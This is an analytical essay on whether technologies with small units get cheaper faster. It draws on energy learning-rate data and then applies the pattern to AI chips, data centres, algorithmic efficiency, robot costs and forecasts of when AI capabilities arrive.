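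A technology with a low learning rate can still succeed. Hydropower's learning rate is close to zero in one dataset, yet it is among the most widely used sources of electricity because it was already cheap. Small products can also survive with low learning rates if they start out cheap or have no close substitute. The lowest rate among the demand technologies is 6%, which is below the cut-off in the example.

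Missing records can also make large technologies look better than they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the projects in their dataset probably performed better than average, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed. They measure cost overruns, but missing records could bias learning rates in the same way. If the worst large projects are missing, complete records would widen the gap between small and large technologies.

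### A list made at launch

To settle the question, researchers would need to choose the technologies before knowing which ones succeeded. For example, they could use trade catalogues and government demonstration programmes from the 1980s to list every energy technology that companies began selling in that decade. They would record each technology's unit size and price at launch, then track its price and production until the present or until the last manufacturer stopped making it.

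Products that disappeared early would be the hardest to measure, since one or two doublings give a very uncertain learning rate. Discarding them would bring back the original bias. Researchers could keep them in the analysis with wide margins of error, or compare every product's price change over its first five years on the market, reporting separately those that lasted less than five years.

A list of about 40 small and 40 large technologies would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, if learning rates have a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups. If the standard deviation is 15 points among small technologies and still 8 among large ones, the study would need about 90 of each. Finding 90 distinct large technologies from one decade would be difficult, so researchers might have to combine several decades or compare technologies across a continuous range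 of sizes instead of in two groups.

Trade directories can record the failures that price surveys miss. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used one to identify 1,718 solar manufacturers that operated in China between 2004 and 2021, including those that later closed. They tracked companies rather than technologies, but a directory could also show when the last supplier of a product left the market. If about a quarter of the small technologies on a launch list became more expensive as production grew, missing failures could explain most of the gap in learning rates.

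## Does size matter within one technology, and has it predicted later costs?

Comparing large and small versions of one technology rules out many rival explanations for the correlation between unit size and learning rate. Small and large wind turbines come from the same industry and benefit from the same suppliers' progress, so age and sector can't explain much of the difference between them. These comparisons give little support to the idea that small units get cheaper faster. Wind turbines became much cheaper while growing about a hundredfold, and large solar projects cost less per watt than small ones that use the same panels. Forecasts based on unit size have not had a fair test since 2020, because most of the relevant technologies have grown too little or have no usable cost record.

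Sweerts and colleagues proposed tests within individual technologies as follow-up work. Such tests are still observational, because size is not assigned at random. Engineers build a bigger turbine once they know how, and developers put it where the wind and the grid connection justify it. Larger versions also tend to come later. If a 3-megawatt turbine is cheap partly because engineers spent 20 years improving 100-kilowatt ones, part of the cost difference between them is due to that experience rather than to size.

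### Many small units came first

Many technologies that now come in large units began with small ones. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that companies working on very different technologies built many small units, often for decades, before making them larger. An industry's fastest growth could come up to 20 years after the growth in unit size.

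A companion chapter, Wilson's *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (2012), measures this experimental stage, called the formative phase. It runs from the first commercial unit until new units reach 10% of the technology's eventual maximum size. The last column below converts the number of units into doublings from the first unit.

| Technology | Length of formative phase | Units built | Doublings |
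|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 40 years | 3,500 | 12 |
| Wind (Denmark) | at least 15 years | more than 1,400 | 10 |
| Coal | 50 years | more than 775 | 10 |
| Natural gas | 50 years | more than 400 | 9 |
| Nuclear | 10 years | 25 | 5 |

The formative phase by definition ends when units stop being small, so the number of units is more informative than their size. Nuclear power stands out. The first commercial reactor, in 1956, had a capacity of 50 megawatts, and within a decade the largest reactors had five times that capacity. Wilson argues that this rapid growth made reactors more complex and contributed to their rising costs.

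Danish wind turbine manufacturers increased turbine sizes slowly for about two decades, then moved quickly. The largest model from Vestas, the leading Danish firm, went from 0.7 megawatts in 1997 to 3 megawatts in 2002. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands pushed for large turbines early, and according to Wilson those efforts did not build a lasting industry. The comparison is thin evidence, because it covers only four countries and they also differed in other ways. It suggests that starting small helps, but not that staying small does, since the Danish firms later built much larger turbines.

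Small size may therefore be a sign that a technology is young rather than a cause of fast learning. Young technologies may get cheaper quickly because engineers are still fixing obvious faults. If so, small units and high learning rates will appear together in a dataset, but making a mature technology smaller will not restore its early learning rate.

However, Wang and colleagues found that learning rates were usually higher after growth took off than during the formative phase, and coal power had its highest learning rate while its unit size was growing fastest. A technology's youth therefore probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. Bento and Wilson (2016) studied 16 energy technologies and found that formative phases lasted 22 years on average, with no sign that unit size explained the differences in length. This is some evidence against the idea that small units let engineers work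 through designs more quickly.

### Wind turbines grew while costs fell

Costs can fall a long way while units grow, as they did in onshore wind. Pratama and colleagues estimate that doubling a turbine's capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by 13.5%, while doubling the number of turbines cut it by 4.7%. Turbines became 100 times larger over the period they studied. That is 6.6 doublings, which at 13.5% each would reduce the cost by 62%. Achieving the same reduction only by building more turbines would have required 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in their number. The researchers attribute 74% of the change in cost to turbine size.

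That share is uncertain, because turbine size and the number of turbines rose together. Coulomb and Neuhoff found that by 2003 larger turbines cost more per unit of energy captured, before counting savings on grid connections. When Healey corrected for size, the Danish learning rate rose slightly. Their results suggest that the industry made progress despite the growth in turbine size, whereas Pratama and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to that growth. Either way, turbines did not have to stay small for costs to fall.

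Learning might still have been faster if turbines had stayed small. In Sweerts and colleagues' fit, a hundredfold increase in unit size is associated with a learning rate 3 percentage points lower. Samadi's review reports lower learning rates for onshore wind in recent studies than in older ones, but the drop is larger than the fit predicts, and the industry also matured over those years. When Pratama and colleagues repeated their estimates for different periods, the savings from size stayed fairly steady, but learning rates varied widely and changed sign for some technologies. They suggest regulation, material prices and exchange rates as possible causes. Because learning rates can vary this much for other reasons, a fall in one technology's rate can't safely be attributed to larger units.

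Offshore wind has the same problem. Its cost rose over roughly the first thousand turbines, while turbine size stayed constant, and then fell quickly as turbines got larger. But developers were also using up the shallow sites near the coast, so the early increase is weak evidence about whether builders were learning.

### The same product in two sizes

Solar power allows a cleaner comparison, because a house and a solar farm can use the same panel. Pratama and colleagues held the panel constant at 300 watts and estimated that each doubling of the number of panels in a project cut the cost per watt by 21.5%. Larger projects spread the cost of electrical equipment, site works and engineering over more panels. The average American solar farm became five times as large in eight years. At this rate, that growth would have cut its cost per watt by 43%, even without any learning.

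The estimate can't apply at every size. A 120-megawatt farm is 14 doublings larger than a 7.2-kilowatt home array, so the estimate implies that the farm would be about 30 times cheaper per watt. Home systems actually cost only a few times more per watt. Either the savings shrink outside the range of projects studied, or some of the savings the regression attributes to project size came from panels getting cheaper in the same years.

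A lower cost at one date also does not imply a faster decline, and the learning rates quoted earlier for rooftop systems and solar farms are not comparable enough to show which gets cheaper faster. Solar farms do show that a large project can be built from small units, combining factory production with economies of scale.

Batteries give a similar result for a different reason. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that packs for stationary storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with $99 for electric cars. Storage packs were the cheapest kind for the first time that year, although storage projects are usually much larger than a car's battery. Competition and chemistry probably matter more than size here. Lithium iron phosphate packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour, and nickel manganese cobalt packs averaged $128.

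Most of the available cost figures for electrolysers come from the companies themselves. The International Energy Agency's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* lists a 50-megawatt system at about $1,200 per kilowatt and a 25-megawatt plant at under $1,450. The larger system costs about 17% less per kilowatt, close to what the 0.7 rule predicts for a doubling in size. But the maker of a 6.5-megawatt model is aiming for roughly half the European average cost, which could make the smallest of the three as cheap per kilowatt as the largest. The three products differ in design and perhaps in what the price includes, and none of these costs has yet been confirmed in large-scale commercial use.

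### What unit size predicted for four technologies

The correlation was published in 2020, so it can also be tested against what happened later. The table gives the learning rate that Sweerts and colleagues' line implies for four technologies that forecasters often discuss. The unit sizes are rough assumptions. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the size is the average power that a plant capturing 4,000 tonnes a year would use.

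| Technology | Assumed unit size | Rate on the fitted line | Recent cost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car battery pack | 100 kW | 16% | Falling, partly because of price competition |
| Direct air capture plant | 0.6 MW | 14% | Too little capacity to judge |
| Electrolyser | 5 MW | 13% | Flat outside China, much lower in China |
| Small modular reactor | 50–300 MW | 10–11% | Too few built to judge |

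Four cases are too few to tell whether the predictions hold. The predicted learning rates differ by only 6 percentage points, while individual technologies typically fall more than 8 points from the line. Even if all four learning rates were measured perfectly, a slope fitted to them would have a standard error of nearly 4 points per tenfold change in size, compared with a predicted slope of 1.5. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that slope would need about 27 new technologies, spread as widely in size as the original 41. Batteries and electrolysers were also in the original dataset, so they don't count as new cases.

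A disappointing cost record can also have causes unrelated to learning. The prices of materials or labour may rise faster than general inflation, which raises a technology's cost in constant dollars even if producers have learned as much as expected. And a technology that has hardly grown should not be expected to have become much cheaper. At a learning rate of 13%, a quarter of a doubling cuts costs by only 3%.

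Battery pack prices fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, in a series published by BloombergNEF's Colin McKerracher. Most of that decline came before 2020, so it can't be used to test a correlation published that year. Average prices fell from $139 in 2023 to $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). The reported annual declines of 20% and 8% are larger than these prices imply, presumably because BloombergNEF adjusts for inflation.

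The direction fits the prediction, but prices have been falling for reasons other than learning. BloombergNEF cites excess factory capacity, intense competition and the move to a cheaper chemistry, which outweighed higher metal prices in 2025. Storage packs became 45% cheaper that year. At a learning rate of 16%, cumulative production would have had to grow almost elevenfold in the year to explain the drop.

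**Small modular reactors.** Developers hope to make these reactors largely in factories, but nobody has yet built enough power stations of one small design to measure a learning rate. The fitted line gives a 50-megawatt reactor only a slightly higher learning rate than a 1,000-megawatt one, 11.3% compared with 9.3%. Under the 0.7 rule, the first small reactor costs about two and a half times as much per megawatt as the first large one. Learning reduces this premium to 46% by the twentieth small reactor. After that, capacity of both kinds would have to grow another 100,000-fold before their costs per megawatt were equal.

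The calculation in the first section was much more favorable to small reactors because it used Dahlgren's averages of 20% for small technologies and 11% for large ones. A developer who expects small reactors to become competitive is therefore relying on factory production to help them far more than the average effect of size in the data would.

Past reactor costs don't settle whether smaller reactors get cheaper faster. In Pratama and colleagues' data, costs fell before 1967, when reactors were small, and rose afterwards. But the early reactors were also getting bigger quickly, and the later ones had to meet stricter safety rules.

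Eisenberger and Realff (2024), in *Path to Low-Cost Direct Air Capture*, say that direct air capture is still in its research phase and that plants capture only thousands of tonnes a year. They argue for the system of one company, Global Thermostat, so their cost estimates of under $50 to $100 a tonne need caution. They report that Katrin Sievert and colleagues concluded that learning would not bring the cost below $100 a tonne. They object that this analysis puts all designs of one type on a single learning curve and leaves out what research could achieve before large-scale production.

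Unit size can't resolve that dispute, because it's unclear which size to use. Eisenberger and Realff's energy figures imply that a plant capturing 4,000 tonnes a year draws about 0.6 megawatts, and one capturing a million tonnes draws about 160. The fitted line gives a learning rate of 14% for the smaller plant and 10.5% for the larger. Eisenberger and Realff think costs have to fall about tenfold, which takes 15 doublings of capacity at the higher rate and 21 at the lower, so the lower rate requires about 50 times as much capacity.

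**Electrolysers** have the most informative record of the three technologies that are not yet widespread. Argus Media, using IEA figures, reports that world capacity grew from 100 megawatts in 2009 to 1 gigawatt in 2023. According to the IEA, capacity then doubled during 2025 to more than 4 gigawatts. At a 13% learning rate, the two doublings since 2023 should have cut costs by about 24%, and the one in 2025 by 13%. Yet installing an electrolyser made outside China cost between $1,900 and $2,500 per kilowatt in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

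Inflation explains part of the longer record. According to the IEA, the costs of materials, services and labour rose steeply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Inflation is a weaker explanation for 2025. A more likely explanation is that the new capacity was mostly in China, so manufacturers elsewhere gained much less than a doubling of their own experience.

In China, installing a locally made electrolyser cost $500 to $1,100 per kilowatt. The IEA attributes the low cost to cheap materials, large factories and experience with big projects, but many of the prices were below manufacturing cost. Chinese factories could make more than 35 gigawatts a year but won orders for 4.7 gigawatts. The low prices therefore overstate how much Chinese producers have learned. Prices elsewhere may have stayed flat because few electrolysers were made there.

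The IEA forecasts a slower fall in costs than the fitted line implies. It expects costs outside China to drop to between $1,500 and $1,900 by 2030 if world capacity reaches about 50 gigawatts, a fall of roughly 7% for each doubling of capacity. It assumes a learning rate of 13% for the stack, the core where water splits into hydrogen and oxygen, but 8% for engineering and construction and 2% to 5% for the remaining equipment. The assumed rate for the stack, which is small and factory-made, is about what its size suggests, and the lower rates for the rest of the plant reduce the average.

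### Shared or separate experience

Electrolyser costs stayed flat in 2025, which is a clear miss if predictions use the IEA's count of capacity, but almost exactly what one should expect if they use a broader count. *The structure of technological learning*, published in April 2026, includes the alkaline electrolysers that chlorine producers have long used, so it starts from about 24 gigawatts. On that count, the roughly 2 gigawatts added in 2025 amount to about a tenth of a doubling, and a 13% learning rate predicts that costs would fall by less than 2%.

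The study compares forecasts that use the same learning rate, 20%, but different assumptions about how knowledge spreads. Its main example is the stack of a PEM electrolyser, a design that uses a membrane and scarce metals such as platinum and iridium. PEM makers start from 24 gigawatts of experience if they benefit fully from work on alkaline machines, but from only about 1 gigawatt if they learn just from their own design. The table shows what it takes to reduce the cost of a Western PEM stack from $600 per kilowatt.

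| Target | Shared learning | Separate learning |
|---|---|---|
| $300 per kW | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 per kW | $890 billion, 6,180 GW | $41 billion, 287 GW |

If learning is shared, halving the cost of PEM requires much more new capacity, because it takes about three doublings in both cases and the starting point is 24 gigawatts rather than 1. Shared learning assumes that alkaline machines have already used up the easy gains, whereas separate learning treats PEM as a young technology that has yet to make them. In the study's scenarios, which run to between 60 and 140 gigawatts, PEM stacks stay more expensive than Western alkaline ones if learning is shared, but eventually become cheaper if it is separate.

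Geography matters more for the rest of the plant, which makes up most of the cost. If only local experience counts, the United States could bring these costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt by building 54 gigawatts, assuming a 10% learning rate. If experience anywhere counts, the world would have to build 189 gigawatts, but other countries would pay for much of it. According to the study, both assumptions are defensible, because equipment and plant designs can cross borders more easily than building permits and construction crews.

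These choices can matter more than unit size. On the fitted line, shrinking an electrolyser from 5 megawatts to 5 kilowatts raises its learning rate from about 13% to 18%, so the growth in capacity needed to halve its cost falls by a factor of 2.7. For the same electrolyser, starting the count at 1 gigawatt instead of 24 reduces the capacity needed by a factor of 24.

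## What does the relationship say about AI, and how much should it move a forecast?

A forecaster can learn very little about AI from unit size. The line fitted to unit size and learning rate gives plausible learning rates for AI chips and robots, but a much lower rate for the data centres that house the chips. Much of the recent progress in AI has also come from better software, which does not depend on how many units a factory has made.

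### What is one unit of AI?

In AI, the unit could be the query, the chip, the rack, the training run, the data centre or the factory that made the chips. Chips process each query that someone sends to a model. A rack holds dozens of chips, and a large data centre has thousands of racks. In the training run that produces a model, many chips work for weeks or months on one long calculation.

Their sizes differ greatly. TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000?* rates Nvidia's Rubin processor at up to 1,800 watts. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72. A rack of the previous generation draws about 140 kilowatts and contains about $5 million of hardware, according to Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre in operation, at about 1,037 megawatts,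 followed by Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts.

A training run also has a size in megawatts, but that size depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose a run requires 10^26 operations, and each chip draws 700 watts and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 processor achieves. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which brings the total to 56 megawatts. The same run would need about 170 megawatts to finish in one month, or 14 megawatts to finish in a year.

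The table applies Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line to four of these units. The last column allows for the scatter of plus or minus 17 percentage points among energy technologies.

| Unit | Capacity | Learning rate on the fitted line | Cost after ten doublings, as a share of the start | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.8 kW | 18% | 13% | 1% to 88% |
| Rack | 140 kW | 15% | 19% | 2% to 118% |
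| Training run | 56 MW | 11% | 30% | 4% to 175% |
| Data centre | 1,037 MW | 9% | 38% | 5% to 210% |

A forecaster who counts data centres expects costs after ten doublings to be almost three times as high as one who counts chips does, even though the machines are the same. The ranges are so wide that either could easily be right.

The query and the factory are poor choices of unit. Nobody makes and installs a query, and its size depends on how many people share the hardware. If 1,000 people use a 140-kilowatt rack at once, each uses 140 watts and the line gives a learning rate of 20%. If 10,000 people use the same rack, the rate rises to 22%. A chip factory is an installed item, but the solar data describe panels rather than panel factories, so counting chips is the consistent choice.

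Among the other four, the choice should depend on which cost the forecaster wants to predict. Someone forecasting the price of computing hardware should use the chip or the rack, and the rack has a good claim because it is what large customers buy. Someone forecasting the cost of a finished site has a harder choice. A data centre resembles a solar farm in that it contains many similar units. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a data centre's servers by dividing the site's power by that of a standard rack, and by that method a site the size of New Carlisle would hold about 7,400 racks of 140 kilowatts. But a data centre also has a large indivisible part. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a data centre gets connected and running affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, and that projects can get stuck waiting for permits and grid connections.

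Measuring size in dollars would change the comparison again. A rack draws about as much power as an electric car accelerating hard but costs about a hundred times as much. Its price is closer to that of a wind turbine than to that of a household appliance.

These sizes also go out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That growth matters less than the choice of unit, because each doubling in power lowers the rate on the fitted line by only half a percentage point.

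### The record for chips

AI chips are getting cheaper at about the rate the fitted line gives. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip performance per dollar improves by 37% a year and that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore falls by 27% a year while capacity doubles 1.7 times. That is a learning rate of about 17%, and the line gives 18% for a single chip.

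The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecaster who ignored unit size would have done about as well by using the average for all 41 energy technologies (16%) or for those that use energy (20%).

The 17% also depends on how fast capacity grows and whether the forecaster counts capacity or chips. If capacity doubled every nine months instead of seven, the same annual improvement would give a rate of 21%. Some of the growth in capacity comes from better chips rather than more of them. In Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers, described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If worldwide capacity growth splits the same way, the learning rate is about 31% per doubling in the number of chips.

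AI chips also share designs, factories and suppliers with the chips in phones and laptops, so experience with those products may count too. If cumulative production of all chips grew by 10% a year, the same improvement would be 90% per doubling. The learning rate for chips is therefore low or extremely high depending on whether analysts count production of AI chips alone or of all chips, and they face the same choice with electrolysers.

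Rack prices are a poor guide to how fast AI output gets cheaper, because newer racks also do far more. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate in which memory alone costs about $2 million, up 435% from the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the rack's price as high as $8.8 million. Yet NVIDIA advertises a cost per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) one-tenth that of the older generation, though a manufacturer will naturally choose a favourable comparison. If the figure is right, and capacity doubled three times between the two generations, the learning rate for AI output would be 54%, three times the rate for raw computing.

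For an ordinary hardware forecast, the chips' own record is a better guide than their size. When production grows steadily, a learning curve forecasts no better than a time trend, and Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for the error of both. With a record of m annual changes, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is then proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. For a forecast five years ahead, the total is 10 if the trend is estimated from five annual changes and 5.5 if it is estimated from fifty. The typical forecast error scales with the square root of the total, so it is only about a third larger with the shorter record. A few years of good chip data are therefore useful.

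A learning curve becomes useful when production growth is about to change. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd 2025) uses one for robots, and Todd has argued in an online discussion that chip progress also depends on sales, because sales pay for research. He expects that if spending on chips stopped growing, research spending would stop growing too, and efficiency gains could fall to almost nothing. The time trend would not predict any slowdown, whereas Wright's law would predict one, though perhaps too mild.

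### Better software

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. In an early OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching a landmark 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times less computing by 2019. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would have made computing 11 times cheaper over the same period. The two gains multiply, so the cost of matching the 2012 system would have fallen by a factor of nearly 500.

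Recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training computing needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. They reached this figure in four steps:

1. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests, and fitted a single capability number to each model and a difficulty to each test.
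2. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to find how capability rises with computing. Models within a family share the same data and methods, so the differences in capability come from scale. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computing.
3. They removed this effect from the scores of leading models. What remained rose by 0.297 a year.
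4. They converted that rise into an equivalent saving in computing, exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. The calculated annual gain is fivefold with the original LLaMA family, fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally.

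Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that many of the recent gains in AI capability came from better algorithms, not just more computing. He also says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Ho and colleagues' figures are roughly consistent with his claim about algorithms. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for 0.297 of that, or just over half.

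The table converts these gains into learning rates, again assuming that computing capacity doubles every seven months.

| What improves | Annual gain | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.37-fold | 17% |
| Capability per unit of training computing | 6-fold | 65% |
| Both together | 8.2-fold | 71% |

The software rate would be 83% with one doubling a year instead of 1.7, and 59% with two. The highest rate among the 41 energy technologies is 39%. The software rate exceeds that if efficiency improves by more than about 2.3-fold a year, which is near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range. On their central estimate, the software rate is more than five standard deviations above the fitted line for a chip.

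That 65% is a learning rate only arithmetically, because making chips does not produce better software. If every chip factory closed for a year, researchers could still find a more efficient training method and run it on the chips they already had. Costs would fall while cumulative production hardly grew, so the apparent learning rate would be close to 100%.

In Nordhaus's model, software counts as outside progress, meaning progress that doesn't depend on output. Software's contribution to the measured exponent is its annual rate of progress divided by the growth rate of output. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year but computing capacity grew at half its present rate, the apparent learning rate would rise from 65% to 88%. If capacity grew at twice its present rate, the apparent learning rate would fall to 41%. A forecaster who treated 65% as fixed would expect software progress to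 speed up in a chip production boom and slow down in a slump, in proportion to the growth rate of capacity.

There is some truth in that expectation, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the computing available to the same researchers makes progress 37% faster. Tadepalli's model is still very different from Wright's law. In the model, a company that keeps its researchers and computing constant keeps improving at the same speed, whereas under Wright's law a factory with constant output improves more and more slowly, because each doubling of its total production takes longer than the last.

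The timing of past accelerations is also evidence that changes in method caused them. Ho and colleagues find that capability began growing nearly twice as fast around April 2024, shortly before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic was later to adopt the same training method on a large scale. Growth in the world's stock of chips can't easily explain why two competitors sped up a year apart.

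### Which mechanisms carry over to AI?

Several of the reasons technologies with small units might improve faster also apply to AI research, if we treat each experiment as a unit. A researcher can test an idea on a small model, drop it if it fails and try another. New models also replace old ones within months, so improvements reach users quickly.

However, small experiments can miss useful improvements, because many improvements help large models much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a design that activates only part of the network for each input saves about 10% of the computing in a run of 10^20 operations, but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale might discard it, and testing it at the larger scale takes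 100,000 times as much computing. A failed training run at the frontier is also expensive, more like a faulty power plant than a bad batch of solar panels.

Producers can learn from repetition when they make chips, but not when they copy AI models. A factory that makes a million chips has a million chances to find defects. Running more copies of a model only duplicates the same file, which teaches engineers nothing about how to train the next model more cheaply. They may learn from how people use the copies, but that depends on the number and variety of users rather than on unit size.

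The mechanisms described in the energy literature apply most strongly to chips. Factories make chips in huge numbers, each generation lasts only a few years, and a chip's components interfere with one another less than an engine's do. Data centres share some of these advantages because they consist mostly of chips, but their buildings and grid connections are ordinary construction.

### Forecasts of robot costs

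Within AI, forecasters most often borrow learning curves for robots, because robots are physical products with a short record. Todd starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. He takes that figure from solar power and notes that other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 20%, the robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings.

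Unit size would hardly change this forecast. Todd reports that Tesla's Optimus robot uses about 0.3 kilowatts, for which the fitted line gives a learning rate of 19.5%. At that rate, the robot would cost $11,400 after ten doublings, compared with $10,700 at 20%. Uncertainty about the learning rate matters far more, since the robot would cost $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%.

The robot's low wattage puts it close to a solar panel on the size axis, which may also make it look simpler than it is. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) count 20 to 40 precision gear sets in a typical humanoid. Optimus has about 50 motorised parts in each hand. If complexity is what slows learning, a humanoid is better compared to a car than to a solar panel.

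Software may affect the cost of robot labour more than the hardware's learning rate does. By Todd's method, a $100,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $3.80 an hour, before maintenance. He estimates that the AI controlling it could initially cost as much as $10 an hour. He expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would reduce that cost to just over one cent within six years.

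In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use learning curves more ambitiously, to forecast how quickly robots could build more robots. They say there is no trustworthy cost curve for robots, so they collect figures from other sectors on how many times production must double to halve the cost. The last column of the table below converts these figures into learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Learning rate |
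|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |

The last two rows measure experience by cumulative research spending rather than units produced, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this and argue that research on robots would probably grow in step with the number of robots. They settle on a range of one to five doublings, which means a learning rate of 13% to 50%.

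They then assume that halving the cost of robots doubles how fast their number can grow. They consider a robot population that at first doubles once a year and grows a billionfold, to the most robots they think the Earth's solar energy could support. The population would eventually double every few hours if it takes three doublings to halve the cost, which is their middle assumption, or every few days if it takes five.

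The choice of unit matters a great deal here. The fitted line's rate for a 0.3-kilowatt robot implies that the population would eventually double every 13 hours. If the unit is a 100-megawatt robot factory, the rate is 11% and the doubling time is 12 days. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that factories or infrastructure with a slower learning curve could hold back the whole process. The calculation also extends a pattern through 30 further doublings, whereas energy researchers consider ten doublings a good amount of data.

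They discuss size directly in one place, where they argue that smaller objects are faster to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small machine has more surface area relative to its volume for taking in materials. But making copies more quickly does not imply that the cost of each copy falls faster with experience.

AI engineers might learn faster than human ones. If they learned ten times as much from each robot, the effect under Wright's law would be the same as having ten times as much experience. At a learning rate of 19.5%, this would cut the cost roughly in half once, and the learning rate would then continue as before.

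Other forecasters don't use learning curves. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots companies could build after a sudden rise in demand, using wartime production, factory construction times and the supply of parts. They estimate that companies made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that the current supply of precision gears would limit output to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year.

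None of these forecasts uses the correlation between unit size and learning rate. Denain and Rivière's estimates also show that a cost forecast depends on how much production grows, as well as on the learning rate. If costs fell 19.5% with each doubling of cumulative production, starting from Todd's price, a humanoid would cost about $24,000 if annual output reached 1.5 million and about $13,000 if it reached 10 million. This assumes that cumulative production grew by the same factor as annual output.

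### When capabilities arrive

A learning rate predicts cost, whereas many AI forecasts predict when a model will first be able to do something. Hardware costs affect that date, but so do how much companies spend and how efficient their software is.

Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The table shows how long a company would take to reach a new capability that needs 1,000 times as much effective computing as today's models, counting both extra hardware and better software. It uses the fitted line's learning rate for a chip and then for a data centre. Spending grows fourfold a year in the first row, software efficiency grows sixfold a year in the first two rows, and the world's computing capacity doubles every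 seven months in every row.

| What grows | 18% learning rate (chip) | 9% learning rate (data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, software and hardware | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Software and hardware | 3.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Hardware only | 20 years | 41 years |

If spending keeps growing and software keeps improving at recent rates, halving the learning rate for hardware delays the capability by about five weeks, because cheaper hardware contributes the least of the three. The learning rate has a large effect only if spending growth and software progress both stop, and in that case chip production would probably not keep doubling every seven months either.

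The calculation is rough. Total spending includes the cost of serving customers, so spending on individual training runs may grow more slowly, and no company can quadruple its budget every year for long. Researchers also don't know how much effective computing a given capability requires. A tenfold error in that requirement would move the date in the first row by about eight months, far more than the choice of learning rate does.

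### Is unit size worth using for AI?

Unit size is most useful for forecasting the cost of robots and other new AI hardware, because forecasters have to choose a learning rate before there is a reliable record. The fitted line can help with that choice even if the relationship isn't causal. It gives a rate close to 20% for a humanoid robot, and the wide range around that rate is a reason not to assume that robots will follow Moore's law just because they contain computers. The rough match for AI chips also suggests that the pattern could plausibly hold outside the energy sector.

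However, the line is based entirely on energy technologies, and classing a robot as a device that uses electricity gives a forecast of 20%, almost the same as measuring its size does. For AI as a whole, the line leaves out software, which contributes more than hardware, and the result depends on whether the forecaster counts chips or data centres as the units.

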